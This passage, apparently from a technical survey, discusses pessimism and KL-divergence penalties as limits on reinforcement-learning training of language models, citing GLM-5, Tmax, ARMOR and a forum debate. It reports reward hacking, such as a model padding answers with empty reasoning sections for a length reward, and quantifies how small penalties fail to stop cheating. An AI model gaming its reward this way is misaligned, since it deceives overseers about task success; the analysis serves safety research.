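Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Several neural networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism to the reward in best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. Its version lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model is less reliable.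 Best-of-N also has a ratio cap. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the N samples is harmful, so the risk is at most N times the risk from a single sample.

Any of these limits, if strict, also restricts what the agent can achieve. People can recognize a win at chess or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept this restriction and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

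### KL penalties in current training

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first developers to train language models from human feedback chose a target divergence and automatically adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to reach it. Later developers mostly used a small fixed β, and many have since dropped the penalty.

According to Lambert, the training methods for the language model GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty. The objective for training agents in the *GLM-5* (2026) report contains no reference policy. *Tmax* (2026) presents a method for training agents that work in the command line. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made breakdowns in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the final method has none.

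One reason for the change is that many rewards now come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and Lambert considers these much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Developers also worry more that, in long tasks, the software generating the answers can differ slightly from the model in training. GLM-5's reasoning training therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities in the two versions differ by more than a factor of 2. Such limits compare the model with a recent version of itself, so they don't keep it near a trusted policy. For example, if every update made an action 20% more likely, 76 updates would make it a million times as likely.

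Other developers still find small penalties useful, mainly to keep training stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, starts with β = 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes it after 80. Without the early penalty, the model's answers lost their variety and its accuracy plateaued sooner.

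Penalties this small guarantee almost nothing about rare disasters. *ARMOR* (2026) gives β = 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With rewards between 0 and 1, that allows up to 1,000 nats of divergence per answer, but 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. *ARMOR* also describes resetting the reference policy to the best model so far. If each stage between resets made a harmful behavior ten times as likely, six stages could turn a one-in-a-million behavior into a near certainty.

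A reply to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the model from writing gibberish, but not from writing long, natural paragraphs that lead to cheating on the task. If the reference policy would cheat in one run out of 1,000, always cheating adds only 6.9 nats of divergence, which is less than 0.001 nats per token in a 10,000-token answer. In the visual-spatial project, the model learned to collect a reward for longer answers by adding empty reasoning sections.

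The person who asked the question was more optimistic. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens actions the model has already tried, and current methods limit how much each update changes its behavior, so a bizarre plan it has never carried out should remain unlikely. Lambert cites evidence that, even without a penalty, this kind of training tends to find solutions close to the original model. But it isn't guaranteed to, and the questioner concedes that safety depends on how much outcomes change, not on how much the probabilities of individual actions change.
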